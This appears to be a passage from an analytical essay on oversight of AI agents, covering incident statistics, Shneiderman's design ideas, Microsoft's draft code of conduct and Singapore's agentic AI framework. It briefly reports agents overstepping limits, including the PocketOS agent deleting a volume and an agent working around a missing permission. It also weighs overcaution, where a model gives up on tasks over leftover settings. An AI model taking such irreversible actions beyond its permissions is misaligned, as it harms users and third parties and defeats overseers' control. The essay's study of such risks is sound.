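Reported incidents support part of this argument. Wang, Zhu and colleagues sorted 695 reported failures of AI agents into 12 types and compared cases of low and high autonomy. All 12 types occurred at both levels, so keeping people closely involved doesn't eliminate any of them. But the high-autonomy cases included irreversible harm and harm to people who had never used the agent. They conclude that what users can see, stop and undo depends heavily on how the agent is set up, as well as on the model. The cases come from news reports and incident databases, which favour dramatic failures, so they can't show how often each type occurs.

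In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued that designers can combine high automation with high human control, so the two do not belong on a single scale. A digital camera sets the focus and exposure automatically, while the photographer chooses the picture, sees a preview and can override the settings. The equivalent for an agent might be a preview of all its changes before they take effect. Railway's website lets customers review a group of changes in this way and discard any of them before applying the rest.

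Shneiderman and Mitchell's group could probably agree on many actual designs. They differ more over how far the camera is a good model for agents. A camera's designers know every setting it can change, so they can give the photographer a control for each. An agent that writes its own commands can do things nobody designed a control for. Shneiderman's combination is therefore easier to achieve when an agent has a small set of well-defined tools than when it can run any program.

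#### Rules in the model or in the surrounding systems

Microsoft wants to build some of the limits into the model itself. In September 2026 it published a 37-page draft code of conduct meant to guide the development of its models from 2027, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts in an interview in Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

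Supervisors would then still see the kind of failure that self-correction removes. An agent that followed the code would leave the spreadsheet where it was and report that it had no permission to move it. The team leader would then call accounts and learn about the audit. The drawback depends on what counts as a rule. A model that treats every refusal as a rule will give up on tasks because of leftover settings that nobody cares about, while one that decides for itself which refusals matter can make the same bad guess as the agent at PocketOS.

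Nobody yet knows how well training on such a code will work. Instructions alone did not stop the agent at PocketOS. Another paper called *SABER* (2026), which tests coding agents in simulated projects, concludes that as well as refusing unsafe requests, models need to choose the operations that require the least access and avoid damaging the project while they work.

Crane argued that enforcement belongs in the services that agents use, since a written rule is only advice to the model. The PocketOS case supports this. An access token with narrower permissions would have stopped the deletion, and an undo period would have made it harmless, whichever model sent the command. But a hosting company can't tell whether a customer really wants to delete a volume, and a file server has no record of whether the team leader has spoken to accounts. A model with the details of the task can better recognise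 an unwanted action that no permission setting covers. Limits in the model are therefore most useful for problems that nobody foresaw, while the worst foreseeable actions need limits that don't depend on the model's judgement.

### What Singapore's framework asks for

Singapore's framework comes closest to an official list of these limits. It advises organisations to give agents only the tools and data they need, and never more access than the person they act for has. It recommends fixed technical barriers over instructions, so an agent that shouldn't use a tool should be unable to call it. It also recommends human approval before irreversible actions such as permanent deletions and payments. If the approval system fails or no supervisor is available, the agent should not be able to act.

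Singapore's framework for agentic AI is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The EU AI Act's oversight duties for high-risk systems will be binding, but they don't prescribe limits such as retry caps or undo periods.

In one of the framework's case studies, Dayos, which sells business software, replaced its system for internal IT requests with an agent. To divide up the work, it rated each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

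| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, questions about the status of a request | Resolve them with the user who asked; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems, corrections to account lists | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, releases to live systems | Nothing; people handle them |

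Dayos says this saves $121,000 a year in licence fees, but the case study doesn't report how often the agent makes mistakes or how many of them the audits find. The audits would help a supervisor learn about errors in requests the agent resolves alone, provided the reviewer looks at how it reached each result.

IMDA also recommends checking whether people still review an agent's proposals before approving them. It suggests tracking how often they reject or change proposals, because a low rate may be a sign that they approve everything. But this rate also falls when the agent improves, as does the rate at which users interrupt Claude Code.
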